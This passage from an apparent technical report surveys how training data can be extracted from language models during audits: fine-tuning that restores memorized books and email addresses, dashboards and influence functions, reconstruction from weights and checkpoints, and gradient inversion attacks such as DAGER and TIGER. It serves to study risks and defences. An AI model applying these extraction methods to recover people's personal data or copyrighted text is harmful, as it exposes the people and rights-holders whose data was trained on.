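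Fine-tuning seems to have mattered more than the gradient search. On the fine-tuned Llama 2 chat model, random tokens produced exact copies in 2.4% of outputs and optimized tokens in 3.0%, a difference of three outputs in 500.

### Fine-tuning that restores recall

Fine-tuning can expose memorized training data that a chat model otherwise rarely reproduces. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to exact copies of at least 50 tokens from a 9-terabyte collection of web text. The rate was about 40 times higher for a related OpenAI model without the chat training. Nasr and colleagues then used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train the chat model to continue text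 instead of answering it. The fine-tuned model produced training text in more than 23% of attempts, and the attack could reconstruct particular news articles and books.

These tests date from late 2023 and early 2024, but more recent models behave similarly. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. In the main test, they trained the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, then gave them summaries of passages from books by 32 other authors. They sampled 100 versions of each passage and measured how much of each book was covered by runs of at least five words that matched the original. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and its longest matching run was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, average coverage across the three models was 48.5%. Coverage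 reached 85% to 90% for some books, and the longest run exceeded 460 words.

The coverage figures are less alarming than they sound, because more than three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, scattered over many samples, and an attacker without the book couldn't tell which samples were right. Only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the text, were in runs of more than 50 words. As with *Harry Potter* in the earlier extraction tests, a few books leaked far more than the average. In GPT-4o's output, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman. The attacker also needs a summary for every 300 to 500 words of the book, and Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write these from the book itself.

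Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels can't have taught the models the text of *Coraline*, so that text must already have been in the weights. Liu and colleagues tested which kinds of fine-tuning data bring out memorized text, using *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the original training data, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning works best when the new data resembles text the model has already memorized.

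The clearest evidence that safety training hides memorized text without removing it comes from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, because Meta published the model both before and after chat training. Coverage reached 92% in the original model, with runs of up to 2,680 words. In the chat version, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

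Fine-tuning can also bring back personal data. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten pairs of names and email addresses that were probably in its training data, then asked it for other people's addresses. They recovered nearly 70% of these addresses for less than $20. In GPT-2, they found that representations of such pairs survived later training in almost every layer except the last. Fine-tuning on a few pairs helped rebuild the last layer's representations of the others.

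Email addresses are easier for the attack to recover because many employers build them from the person's name, and ten examples may be enough to teach a model the pattern. On GPT-2, the attack recovered up to 35% of the targeted Enron addresses but only 2% of social security numbers in another dataset. Nobody can work out a social security number from a name, so the 2% figure is probably a better guide to how well fine-tuning restores isolated secrets.

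The fine-tuning in an ordinary audit may restore much less, because an auditor checking whether dangerous abilities return isn't teaching the model to continue documents. In Ko and colleagues' test on the Llama 2 chat model, exact copies fell from 1.2% to 0.7% of outputs after fine-tuning on ordinary data, while near-exact copies rose from 1.8% to 3.6%. These differences amount to only a few outputs, and none of the experiments above measured recall after an audit that used fine-tuning to test for dangerous abilities.

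Accidental exposure of training data is more likely when the fine-tuning data is literary or documentary. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of the copied passages longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the summary described. Someone who fine-tunes a model to test its writing could therefore receive copyrighted text without asking for it.

The researchers attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so OpenAI's customers could do the same. When a developer already sells fine-tuning of a model, letting an auditor fine-tune it on similar terms exposes little more training data. If the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning to customers, the added exposure could be larger than from any other tool in this section. Google's filter blocked some of Gemini's recitations, so an auditor testing without it might see text that Liu and colleagues did not.

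### Tools that display training text

Two common interpretability tools can show an auditor training data that the model never memorized, because the developer supplies the text.

One is the feature dashboard. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

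h ≈ Σ f_i(h) d_i,

where d_i is a direction, called a feature, and f_i(h) is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. The mathematics doesn't reveal what a feature stands for. To find out, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, record the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and display them on a page called a dashboard. If the top passages are all about bridges, the feature probably has something to do with bridges.

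If the developer runs its own training data through the model, the dashboard displays that data. For a feature that responds to medical notes, it will show medical notes, and for a very specific feature, it might show one person's record. Such specific features may exist. Marchyok and colleagues cite researchers who used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with individual private records.

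The developer can avoid this by running public text through the model instead. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dashboards, does this for Google's Gemma models, whose own training data is secret. The method works well for features that respond to common subjects. But a feature that responds mainly to confidential material, such as safety training examples or user conversations, may have no good match in public text, which would make it hard for the auditor to interpret. Made-up examples in the same format could partly solve this problem.

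The other tool is the influence function, which estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular output. For a training document z and an output q, the score is

influence(z, q) = ∇ℓ(θ; q) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z),

where H is the Hessian, as in the Inverse Hessian Attack, and researchers approximate it for large models. The score estimates how much the loss on q would fall if z had counted slightly more in training. An auditor who sees a model threaten a user could rank the training documents by influence and read the top few to learn where the behavior came from.

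Reading those documents is the purpose of the exercise. Public text can't replace them, because ranking it would only show which documents could have encouraged the threat if the model had trained on them, not which ones did. An auditor with only the weights can't compute the ranking, because someone has to run each candidate document through the model. The developer can instead do the ranking itself and describe the top documents ("fan fiction about a rogue computer") without handing them over, although the auditor then has to trust the description.

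Influence rankings and dashboards built from training data disclose text by design, even to an honest auditor. The developer controls this disclosure by choosing what text to put in and what to show. The logit lens, steering, prompt searches and fine-tuning can work without any secret text, so the developer can't control disclosure that way. These methods disclose training data mainly when someone uses them to look for it.

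Some of that misuse would be easy to recognize, because only a privacy audit would need to optimize a steering vector to produce phone numbers or fine-tune a model on real people's email addresses. Other misuse would look like normal work. Ko and colleagues' search adapts an algorithm that researchers also use to find jailbreaks, and Liu and colleagues' training examples could have come from a company building a writing assistant.

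## Reconstructing training data from weights and checkpoints

All the attacks described so far run the model on some text and examine the result. Someone with a copy of the weights can also try to work backwards from them to the training data that produced them. Researchers have recovered training data this way from small image classifiers under special conditions. From language models, they have recovered the subject of the training data and useful substitutes for it, but not the text itself.

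### Solving for the training images

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort images into two groups, such as animals and vehicles. The network outputs a number Φ(θ; x) for each image x, whose sign is its answer. The label y is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, so the product yΦ, called the margin, is positive when the answer is right.

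Training continues to change the weights even after the network classifies every image correctly, because the loss, log(1 + e^(−yΦ)), keeps falling as the margins grow. The images with the smallest margins have the largest gradients, so they come to determine the direction in which the weights grow. For a suitable network, theorists had already proved that the weights approach a direction that satisfies

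θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

The weights are a weighted sum of gradients on the training images. The coefficient λ_i is zero for every image whose margin is above the minimum, so the attack can recover only images at the minimum margin.

The attacker knows θ and the design of the network, which leaves the images and coefficients as unknowns. Haim and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted both to minimize

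‖θ − Σ λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)‖²,

with penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and trained on 500 images. For small color images, this gives about 4.1 million equations, one per weight, and the training set contains about 1.5 million pixel values. With more equations than unknowns, there is some hope of a solution close to the real data.

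The attack recovered dozens of images. The paper displays the best 45 from each of two datasets, and they are noisy but closely resemble the originals. However, Haim and colleagues found the good reconstructions by comparing about 100,000 candidates, produced in 100 runs of the attack, with the real training images. An attacker without those images would need another way to identify them. The networks had also trained for a million passes over the data, and reconstruction became harder as the training set grew.

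*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo et al., 2023) extended the method to networks with more than two classes and to other loss functions. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman et al., 2025) reports that attacks of this kind still work only on simple networks and on datasets of up to a few thousand examples. It uses the same equations for the easier task of membership inference, by checking which records in a pool of candidates fit the weights best.

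### Different datasets that fit the same weights

Haim and colleagues could not explain why their search found real images when the equation might have other solutions. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that it has infinitely many solutions for networks with ReLU neurons, the type Haim's team used. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged, so in a two-layer network the gradient changes linearly with the image as long as the same neurons stay active. Suppose one training image is replaced with two copies, shifted by equal amounts in opposite directions, each with half the original coefficient. The gradients of the copies average to the gradient of the original, so the equation still holds. A similar argument allows two images to be blended into one.

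The copies can be arbitrarily far from the original if the training images do not span the input space. For example, if a corner pixel is zero in every image, the first-layer weights attached to it are also zero, because those weights are sums of training images. The pixel then has no effect on the network's output, so copies with values of +1,000 and −1,000 there satisfy the equation as well as the real image does.

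Refael and colleagues argue that the attack depends on prior knowledge about the data, such as knowing that an image would not have a pixel value of 1,000. To test this, they added a constant to every pixel in the training set without telling the attacker. When the constant was 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training images, and when it was 5, they failed entirely. The researchers concede that an attacker might be able to infer the range of the data from the model itself.

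*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) answers the objection only in part. It proves that the equations have a unique solution for two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to the third power or higher. Such neurons have no straight segments, so splitting an image in two no longer works. But for cubic neurons and images with d pixel values, the proof requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, or 4.7 million for the small color images above. It also doesn't cover ReLU networks.

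*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf et al., 2026) assumes that the attacker has the initial weights as well as the final ones. It finds that in two-layer networks, the change in the first layer's weights during training roughly reveals which directions the data occupies. An attacker who searches only in those directions can rule out solutions like the corner pixel without knowing anything else about the data. The paper also proves that an attacker can approximately recover every training example, but the proof covers only sufficiently wide networks whose first layer stays fixed at its random initial values.

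Two of the researchers who raised the objection co-wrote *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026). The paper adapts the attack to three optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, and removes the penalty on impossible pixel values. The table shows the average similarity between the 30 best reconstructions and the matching training images. Identical images score 1, and the researchers consider anything above 0.4 recognizable.

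| Optimizer | Handwritten digits | Color images |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.431 | 0.551 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.346 | 0.229 |
| Adam | 0.249 | 0.138 |

So the attack can recover recognizable images without a rule about pixel values, at least from networks trained with Muon. Networks trained with Adam are harder to attack because the corresponding equation depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs, which reveals little about the images. Adam and its variants have long been the usual choice for language models, although some developers now use Muon.

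These results show that a search can end near real images, even though ReLU networks still allow other solutions where it might have ended. Habani and colleagues, like Haim's team, needed the training images to identify the best reconstructions. An attacker without those images could recover a real one and still have no proof that it was real.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, gave the attacker much more information: the final weights, the training procedure and every training record except one. For simple models such as logistic regression, this is enough to recover the missing record z exactly. When such a model finishes training, the gradients on all its records add up to zero, so

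∇ℓ(θ; z) = −Σ ∇ℓ(θ; z_i),

where the sum covers the records the attacker already has. The attacker computes the right-hand side and solves for z.

Neural networks require more work. The attacker trains thousands of imitation models, each on the known records plus one substitute image, then trains another network to reconstruct each model's substitute image from its weights. Balle and colleagues tested this on 1,000 missing images from each of two datasets. The table shows the average squared error per pixel, where lower is better. The baseline is the closest match among images the attacker already had.

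| Attacker's access | Handwritten digits | Color images |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: closest known image | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Final and initial weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Model's outputs only | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Final weights, initial weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack still beat the baseline when it used the trained model's output scores instead of its weights, but it failed when the attacker didn't know the initial weights. The attacker's knowledge of the training run therefore mattered more than white-box access to the trained model.

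Balle and colleagues call this attacker unrealistic. They chose it because a defense that stops such a well-informed attacker will also stop weaker ones. Like the Inverse Hessian Attack, their attack requires more knowledge of the training data and more computation than an auditor of a language model is likely to have. The nearest realistic case is a developer that fine-tunes a public model on a public dataset plus one client's confidential file. An auditor would then know the initial weights and most of the data, but would still have to repeat the fine-tuning thousands of times. The client's file would also be text, and Balle and colleagues tested only images.

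### Selecting likely documents from a public corpus

An attacker reconstructing an image can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the equations fit better. This doesn't work for text, because no token is only slightly different from "cat". *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects documents from an existing collection instead of trying to generate them.

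Their method, SELECT, needs the weights before fine-tuning, θ_0, and after it, θ_f. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a document that resembles the training data should have a gradient that points away from the observed change. Its score is

s(x) = −∇ℓ(θ_0; x) · (θ_f − θ_0).

SELECT adds one document at a time so that the combined gradient of the selected set matches the change in the weights. Simply choosing the documents with the highest scores works badly because many of them are nearly the same. To save computation, SELECT uses only the gradient of the last layer.

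In the main tests, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10,000 texts. They then used SELECT to pick 1,000 documents from a pool that contained none of those texts, and trained a new model on the selected documents. For the classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplied the labels. The Llama rows give perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model and task | Random documents | SELECT | Real training data |
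|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 66% correct | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | 40% correct | 60% | 88% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 55% correct | 64% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights, web text | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, web text | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

Training on the selected documents achieved much of what training on the real data did, but their content was hardly any closer to the real data than that of randomly chosen documents. For the larger Llama model, the embedding distance between the chosen and real texts was 1.329 with SELECT and 1.331 with random choice. On news topics, SELECT reduced the distance from 1.11 to 1.07. Replacing all its choices with real training texts would have reduced it to about 0.69. A competitor might value such a dataset, but a person whose emails were in the original would have lost almost no privacy.

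The weights were not always necessary. Morris and colleagues also chose documents by how well a model predicted them, which requires only token probabilities. For the smaller Llama model, this gave a perplexity of 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's 2.61. For the larger one, it gave 2.76, clearly worse than SELECT's 2.30.

SELECT could threaten privacy more directly if the pool contained the real documents. When Morris and colleagues increased the share of real documents in the pool from about 10% to 90%, the selected set became more accurate and more similar to the original. Part of that improvement is automatic, since even a random selection would contain more real documents. The attacker must also already have the documents, so success would be membership inference rather than recovery of unknown text.

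A more direct attempt tried to recover text from LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that turns users' documents into such adapters. The researchers trained a decoder on almost 30,000 documents and their adapters, then tried to reconstruct 100 other documents from their adapter weights alone. A stronger decoder built on Llama wrote fluent text but failed to recover the key information. A better decoder might recover more, but these attackers already had an unusually large number of documents matched with their adapters.

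### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

The general subject of fine-tuning data is much easier to recover. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference in activations halfway through the network,

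δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before),

where h_j is the hidden state at token j. They translated δ_j into likely tokens with the logit lens and a related tool, and also used it as a steering vector. For a model fine-tuned on invented facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "culinary". With steering, a request for a joke produced what looked like a baking manual.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The training data included invented facts, bad medical or financial advice, and games in which the model had to hide a word. The researchers measured how informative the traces were by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both versions of each model. Compared with agents that could only ask questions, this agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning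 and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Those details were facts about what the model had learned, not passages from its training data. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers that another model had generated. The traces pointed to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steered outputs resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content, but Minder and colleagues measured similarity in meaning and did not report verbatim copies.

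The traces may also be weaker in commercial models. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting to data in which every example shares a theme, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. Developers usually post-train chat models on many subjects at once. A model that a hospital or law firm has fine-tuned on one kind of document is more like the models in the experiments.

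An auditor may not need activations to identify the subject of the fine-tuning data. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the models before and after fine-tuning give to each possible next token, then ranks the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. An auditor with grey-box access to both versions could do this. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) uses internal access to train an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in plain language. For most of these methods, access to the earlier version matters at least as much as access to internal values.

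Safety auditors often have good reason to look for the subject of the fine-tuning data, since an audit should uncover a hidden purpose in the fine-tuning. But the subject can be confidential. If an auditor finds traces of one company's name and the word "merger" in a bank's model, they have learned a secret without reading any of the bank's files.

### What a series of checkpoints adds

The change between two checkpoints is the sum of all the updates made between them. For plain gradient descent, with B_t as the batch used at step t,

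θ_b − θ_a = −α Σ ∇ℓ(θ_t; B_t), for t from a to b − 1.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for one pass over 10,000 conversations, in 100 batches of 100. An auditor who has only the final model can't measure how fine-tuning changed the weights. With the starting model as well, the auditor can measure one change, which combines the effects of all 10,000 conversations. If the auditor also has a checkpoint from after every ten batches, they can measure ten changes, each from 1,000 conversations.

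Closely spaced checkpoints also make the calculations more accurate. SELECT measures gradients at the original weights, but the gradient on a document may point in a different direction later in training. Intermediate checkpoints would show the path training actually took. Morris and colleagues call the lack of them a significant disadvantage, and they substituted artificial ones along a straight line between the two real versions.

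Research on image classifiers gives some idea of how much an earlier version of a model can help with reconstruction. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) lists a success rate of 2.2% for an attack that uses only the final weights. An attack that also uses the initial weights reached 23.2% on a network 1,024 neurons wide and 95.2% on one 4,096 wide. The networks were trained in different ways, so the initial weights don't account for the whole difference.

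For language models, a series of checkpoints could improve membership inference more than reconstruction. An auditor with a candidate document can compute its loss at every checkpoint. If the loss falls sharply in one interval while the loss on similar documents doesn't, the developer probably trained the model on that document during that interval. The series may also include a checkpoint that can reproduce a passage the final model no longer can.

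Auditors now ask for series of checkpoints, which can show when in training a dangerous behavior appeared. How much more training data a series exposes depends on how much the model processed between checkpoints. In pretraining, that can be billions of tokens, and one document barely changes the weights. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that a few checkpoints can divide them into much smaller groups. If checkpoints are one step apart, the difference between them is the update from a single batch. Optimizer states saved with the checkpoints can also contain running averages of recent gradients.

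## Recovering inputs from gradients and activations

The gradient from a single training step reflects much less text than the change in a model's weights over a whole training run. If the batch is small enough, an attacker can work out exactly what was in it. Researchers study this technique, called gradient inversion, mainly because of federated learning, in which several organizations train one model together. Each organization computes gradients on its own data and sends only the gradients to a central server. Whoever runs the server knows the model's weights and sees every gradient, and an auditor can have the same access.

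### How a gradient records its input

Much of a language model consists of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b, so its output is y = xW + b. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, often called the output error. For a single input, the gradients on the layer's own weights and biases are

∂ℓ/∂W_ij = x_i δ_j and ∂ℓ/∂b_j = δ_j.

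The weight gradient is the input times the output error, and the bias gradient is the output error alone. Dividing one by the other gives the input:

x_i = (∂ℓ/∂W_ij) / (∂ℓ/∂b_j).

If the bias gradient is 0.1 and the weight gradients are 0.2 and −0.5, the inputs were 2 and −5. Many language models have no biases, but each column of the weight gradient is still a multiple of the input x. An attacker can compare the column's direction with the directions of the known token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model.

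With several inputs, the contributions add up:

∂ℓ/∂W_ij = Σ_k x_ki δ_kj,

where k runs over the inputs. Division no longer works, because an entry of 0.7 could be 0.2 + 0.5 or 0.9 − 0.2. Even one sentence causes this problem in a language model, since the layer processes each token as a separate input. A 20-token sentence produces a sum of 20 products.

Early attacks dealt with the sum by trial and error. The attacker makes up a dummy batch B, computes its gradient, and adjusts the batch until that gradient matches the observed one:

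minimize D(∇ℓ(θ; B), ∇ℓ(θ; B*)) over B,

where B* is the real batch and D measures the distance between two gradients. As with reconstruction from weights, this works better on images than on text, because an attacker can't change a token slightly. Attackers therefore adjusted the embeddings, which are continuous, and replaced each with the nearest real token at the end. According to Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, this recovered some of the right tokens but often in the wrong order, because the gradient depends much more on which tokens are present than on their positions.

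An attack called LAMP added a second language model to favor fluent sentences. Against GPT-2, its reconstructions of sentences from film reviews still scored only 31 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 when the batch held one sentence, and 6 when it held four. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words the reconstruction and the original share. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attacks could recover data exactly only from a batch of one example.

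### Testing every token in the vocabulary

The LAMP scores come from *DAGER* (2024), which introduced an attack of the same name that works well on text. The attack relies on the vocabulary being finite. An attacker can easily test 50,000 possible tokens, whereas testing every possible image is infeasible.

Let Z be a matrix with one row for each token in the batch, holding the vector that represents the token when it enters an attention layer. Each row has d entries, where d is the model's hidden size (768 for the smallest GPT-2). The layer multiplies Z by a weight matrix W_Q to get Q, and the gradient on that matrix is

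∂ℓ/∂W_Q = Zᵀ (∂ℓ/∂Q).

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors in Z. For a batch of b tokens, the gradient's rank, which is the number of independent directions among its columns, is therefore at most b. When b is smaller than d, the columns normally span a b-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space, and the vector of every token in the batch lies in that subspace. The vector of a token outside the batch almost never does, just as a random arrow in a room almost never lies flat on a given tabletop.

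The attack uses this fact in two stages:

1. For each token in the vocabulary and each position, compute the vector z that would enter the first attention layer and measure its distance from the slice, ‖z − proj(z)‖, where proj(z) is the nearest point in the slice. Keep the tokens whose distance is close to zero.
2. Build sentences from the surviving tokens, one token at a time, and test each partial sentence in the same way against the gradient of the second attention layer. The vector there depends on all the tokens so far, so only the correct order passes.

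In one example with GPT-2, a batch of 32 sentences contained 391 tokens. The first stage cut the candidates for a sentence's first token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second stage identified the 32 correct ones.

The method fails once the number of tokens in the batch exceeds the hidden size. The slice then fills the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test, whether or not it was in the batch. The table shows the ROUGE-1 scores on film review sentences.

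| Model | Hidden size | 16 sentences | 32 sentences | 64 sentences | 128 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

GPT-2's limit of 768 tokens is about 580 words, and Llama 2's limit is about 3,100 words. Larger models usually have larger hidden sizes, so their gradients can expose more text at once. The attack works at any point in training, whether or not the model has memorized the text. It takes a moderate amount of compute, and a batch of 128 sentences took more than two hours on Llama 2.

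### Larger batches and noisier gradients

Three newer attacks address conditions that made earlier ones fail. Feng, Chegne and colleagues designed one, called GRAB, to work under common training conditions. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, switches off a random set of neurons at each step, which disturbs the gradient. Developers may also freeze the embedding table, whose gradient can otherwise show directly which tokens were in the batch. GRAB estimates the text and the switched-off neurons together, then searches for the best word order. It recovered up to 92.9% of the training text in the easier settings of earlier studies. With dropout on and embeddings frozen, Feng and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier attack by up to 48.5 percentage points. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, small models that classify text instead of generating it.

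*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets batches of long documents. The attack first uses the gradients of individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, to choose a pool of likely tokens. It assembles these into many candidate passages and computes each one's gradient, then searches for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed gradient. This comparison can use far more of the gradient than DAGER's test on a single matrix, so the hidden size is less of a limit.

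On batches of eight film reviews, each cut to at most 512 tokens, SOMP scored 88.4 on ROUGE-1 and 73.5 on ROUGE-2 against GPT-J, compared with 69.3 and 39.2 for DAGER. With 16 reviews, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6 on what the paper labels ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words in the same order. That label may be wrong, because the same table's figures for smaller batches match the ROUGE-2 figures in the appendix. For batches of up to 128 reviews, Li and Li show the results only in a chart and describe the output as "meaningful text", which is a much weaker claim than exact recovery.

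DAGER is also sensitive to small errors in the gradient. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces its pass-or-fail test with a gradual search. TIGER starts from random embeddings, moves them closer to the slices from up to 15 layers, and then picks the nearest real tokens. The researchers attacked Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, using 16-token sequences. On exact gradients from batches of eight, TIGER had a ROUGE-1 score of 92.2 and DAGER had 85.8. With a very small amount of random noise added to each gradient entry, DAGER's score fell to zero, while TIGER's was still 83.9. With 100 times as much noise, TIGER scored 71.1 on a single sequence but only 19.4 on batches of eight. Even that much noise barely affected the accuracy of a model trained on such gradients, so a developer can't assume that noise hides the text if it is small enough to preserve accuracy.

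Rounding had a similar effect. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in BF16, a 16-bit number format, TIGER's score on batches of four fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. The DAGER paper had reported scores above 99 at 16-bit precision on other models, so the failure may depend on the number format or on how the attacker sets the thresholds.

TIGER also worked on EmbeddingGemma, a model with 300 million weights that turns texts into embeddings. TIGER's ROUGE-1 score was 60.3 on a batch of 16 sequences, or 256 tokens in total. The largest Gemma 3 test had 128 tokens. Kalikman and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like DAGER, loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches the hidden size.

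A developer can also change the text before computing gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that replaces each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar embedding. The defence chooses the replacements that change the model's hidden states least, so the model still learns roughly what it would have learned from the original text. The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and the defence remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked. In tests of classification and text generation, models trained on the altered text performed about as well as models trained on the original. But an auditor who wants to know how a particular document affected a model would then be studying an altered version of that document.

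### Whose text produced the gradient

Gradient inversion recovers the text used to compute a gradient, not the text the model was trained on earlier. If an auditor writes a prompt about making explosives, computes the gradient and inverts it, the result is the auditor's own prompt. Inversion likewise reveals nothing new in nearly all the ways auditors ordinarily use gradients, such as searching for jailbreaks, testing which parts of a model affect an answer, and fine-tuning on their own examples. These gradients can still help show whether a known text was in the training data, as in the membership attacks described earlier.

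The danger arises when the auditor receives gradients from text that the developer holds and the auditor hasn't seen. This could happen through training logs, for example. Developers often record the overall size of the gradient at each step, a single number that is useless for inversion. Few developers would have reason to save the full gradient at every step, because it has as many entries as the model has weights. But a developer investigating a sudden failure in training might save the full gradients from the steps around it, and those files could reach an auditor studying the same failure.

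Attribution tools are a more likely source. The influence functions described earlier require a gradient for every training document. If the developer returns only the final scores, the auditor gets one number per document. Returning the gradients as well gives the auditor the easiest case for inversion, because each gradient comes from a single document. DAGER recovered a 512-token legal text perfectly from its gradient on GPT-2. An interface that accepts a document's ID and returns its gradient could therefore let the auditor recover the document, even if the developer never displays any text.

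Attribution scores may also leak information about a hidden document. A simple score is the dot product of the document's gradient and a query's gradient, so an auditor who chooses the queries can collect many equations that constrain the document's gradient. Recovering the whole gradient this way would normally take an enormous number of queries, but an auditor who already suspects what the document says could check that guess with a few.

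This risk first arose in federated training. If several hospitals train a model together, an auditor who inspects the central server can see each hospital's gradients, and the attacks work best on gradients from small batches of short notes. A developer that keeps all its data in one place doesn't send gradients between organizations, but it could create a similar risk by adding its own confidential safety examples to an auditor's fine-tuning batches and returning the combined gradient.

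### What an optimizer state contains

The remaining source is the optimizer state that developers often save with a checkpoint so that they can resume training. Adam, the optimizer mentioned earlier, keeps a running average of past gradients called the first moment. With the usual decay of 0.9, it updates this average at each step by

m_t = 0.9 m_{t−1} + 0.1 g_t,

where g_t is the gradient from the current batch. The newest batch has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. The last ten batches together make up about 65% of the average, so the first moment is roughly an average over ten batches.

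The optimizer state of a frontier model in pretraining would combine far too much text to invert. Suppose each batch has 4 million tokens and the model's hidden size is 16,384, both plausible figures for a very large model. Ten batches contain 40 million tokens, about 2,400 times DAGER's limit for that model. Li and Li's largest test of SOMP used batches of at most 128 × 512 = 65,536 tokens and recovered their text imperfectly. The optimizer state would combine about 600 times as much text.

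An auditor with the optimizer states from two consecutive steps can do better. Rearranging the formula gives

g_t = 10 m_t − 9 m_{t−1},

which isolates the gradient from a single batch. In pretraining, that would still be 4 million tokens, about 60 times as many as in SOMP's largest batch.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can involve fewer tokens. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model with a hidden size of 4,096 in batches of eight notes, each 40 tokens long. Ten batches contain 3,200 tokens, which is below DAGER's limit. Older batches would still contribute a little to the optimizer's average, much like the added noise that made DAGER fail but only weakened TIGER. The weights also change between batches, so the gradients in the average don't all come from the same model. An attacker with two consecutive optimizer states could avoid most of these difficulties and invert a single batch of 320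 tokens.

Recovering training text from Adam's running average of gradients, called the first moment, is plausible but unproven, because the published tests used raw gradients or weight changes from plain gradient descent. One of *DAGER*'s experiments suggests that weights changing during training are not a serious obstacle. A simulated participant trained GPT-2 on 16 sentences for ten passes, in batches of four, and shared only the total change in the weights. The attack still had a ROUGE-1 score of 95.4. An auditor with two closely spaced checkpoints could try the same attack if the developer had used plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each entry before it changes the weights, which disrupts the pattern that DAGER relies on. The first moment averages the gradients before this rescaling, so it may reveal more about a small fine-tuning dataset than the checkpoints do.

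Developers can easily avoid this exposure by deleting the optimizer state before they share a checkpoint. An auditor doesn't need it to run the model, read its activations or compute new gradients, and can start fine-tuning with an empty one. Only an audit that has to continue the original training run exactly would be harder without it.

### Recovering prompts from hidden states

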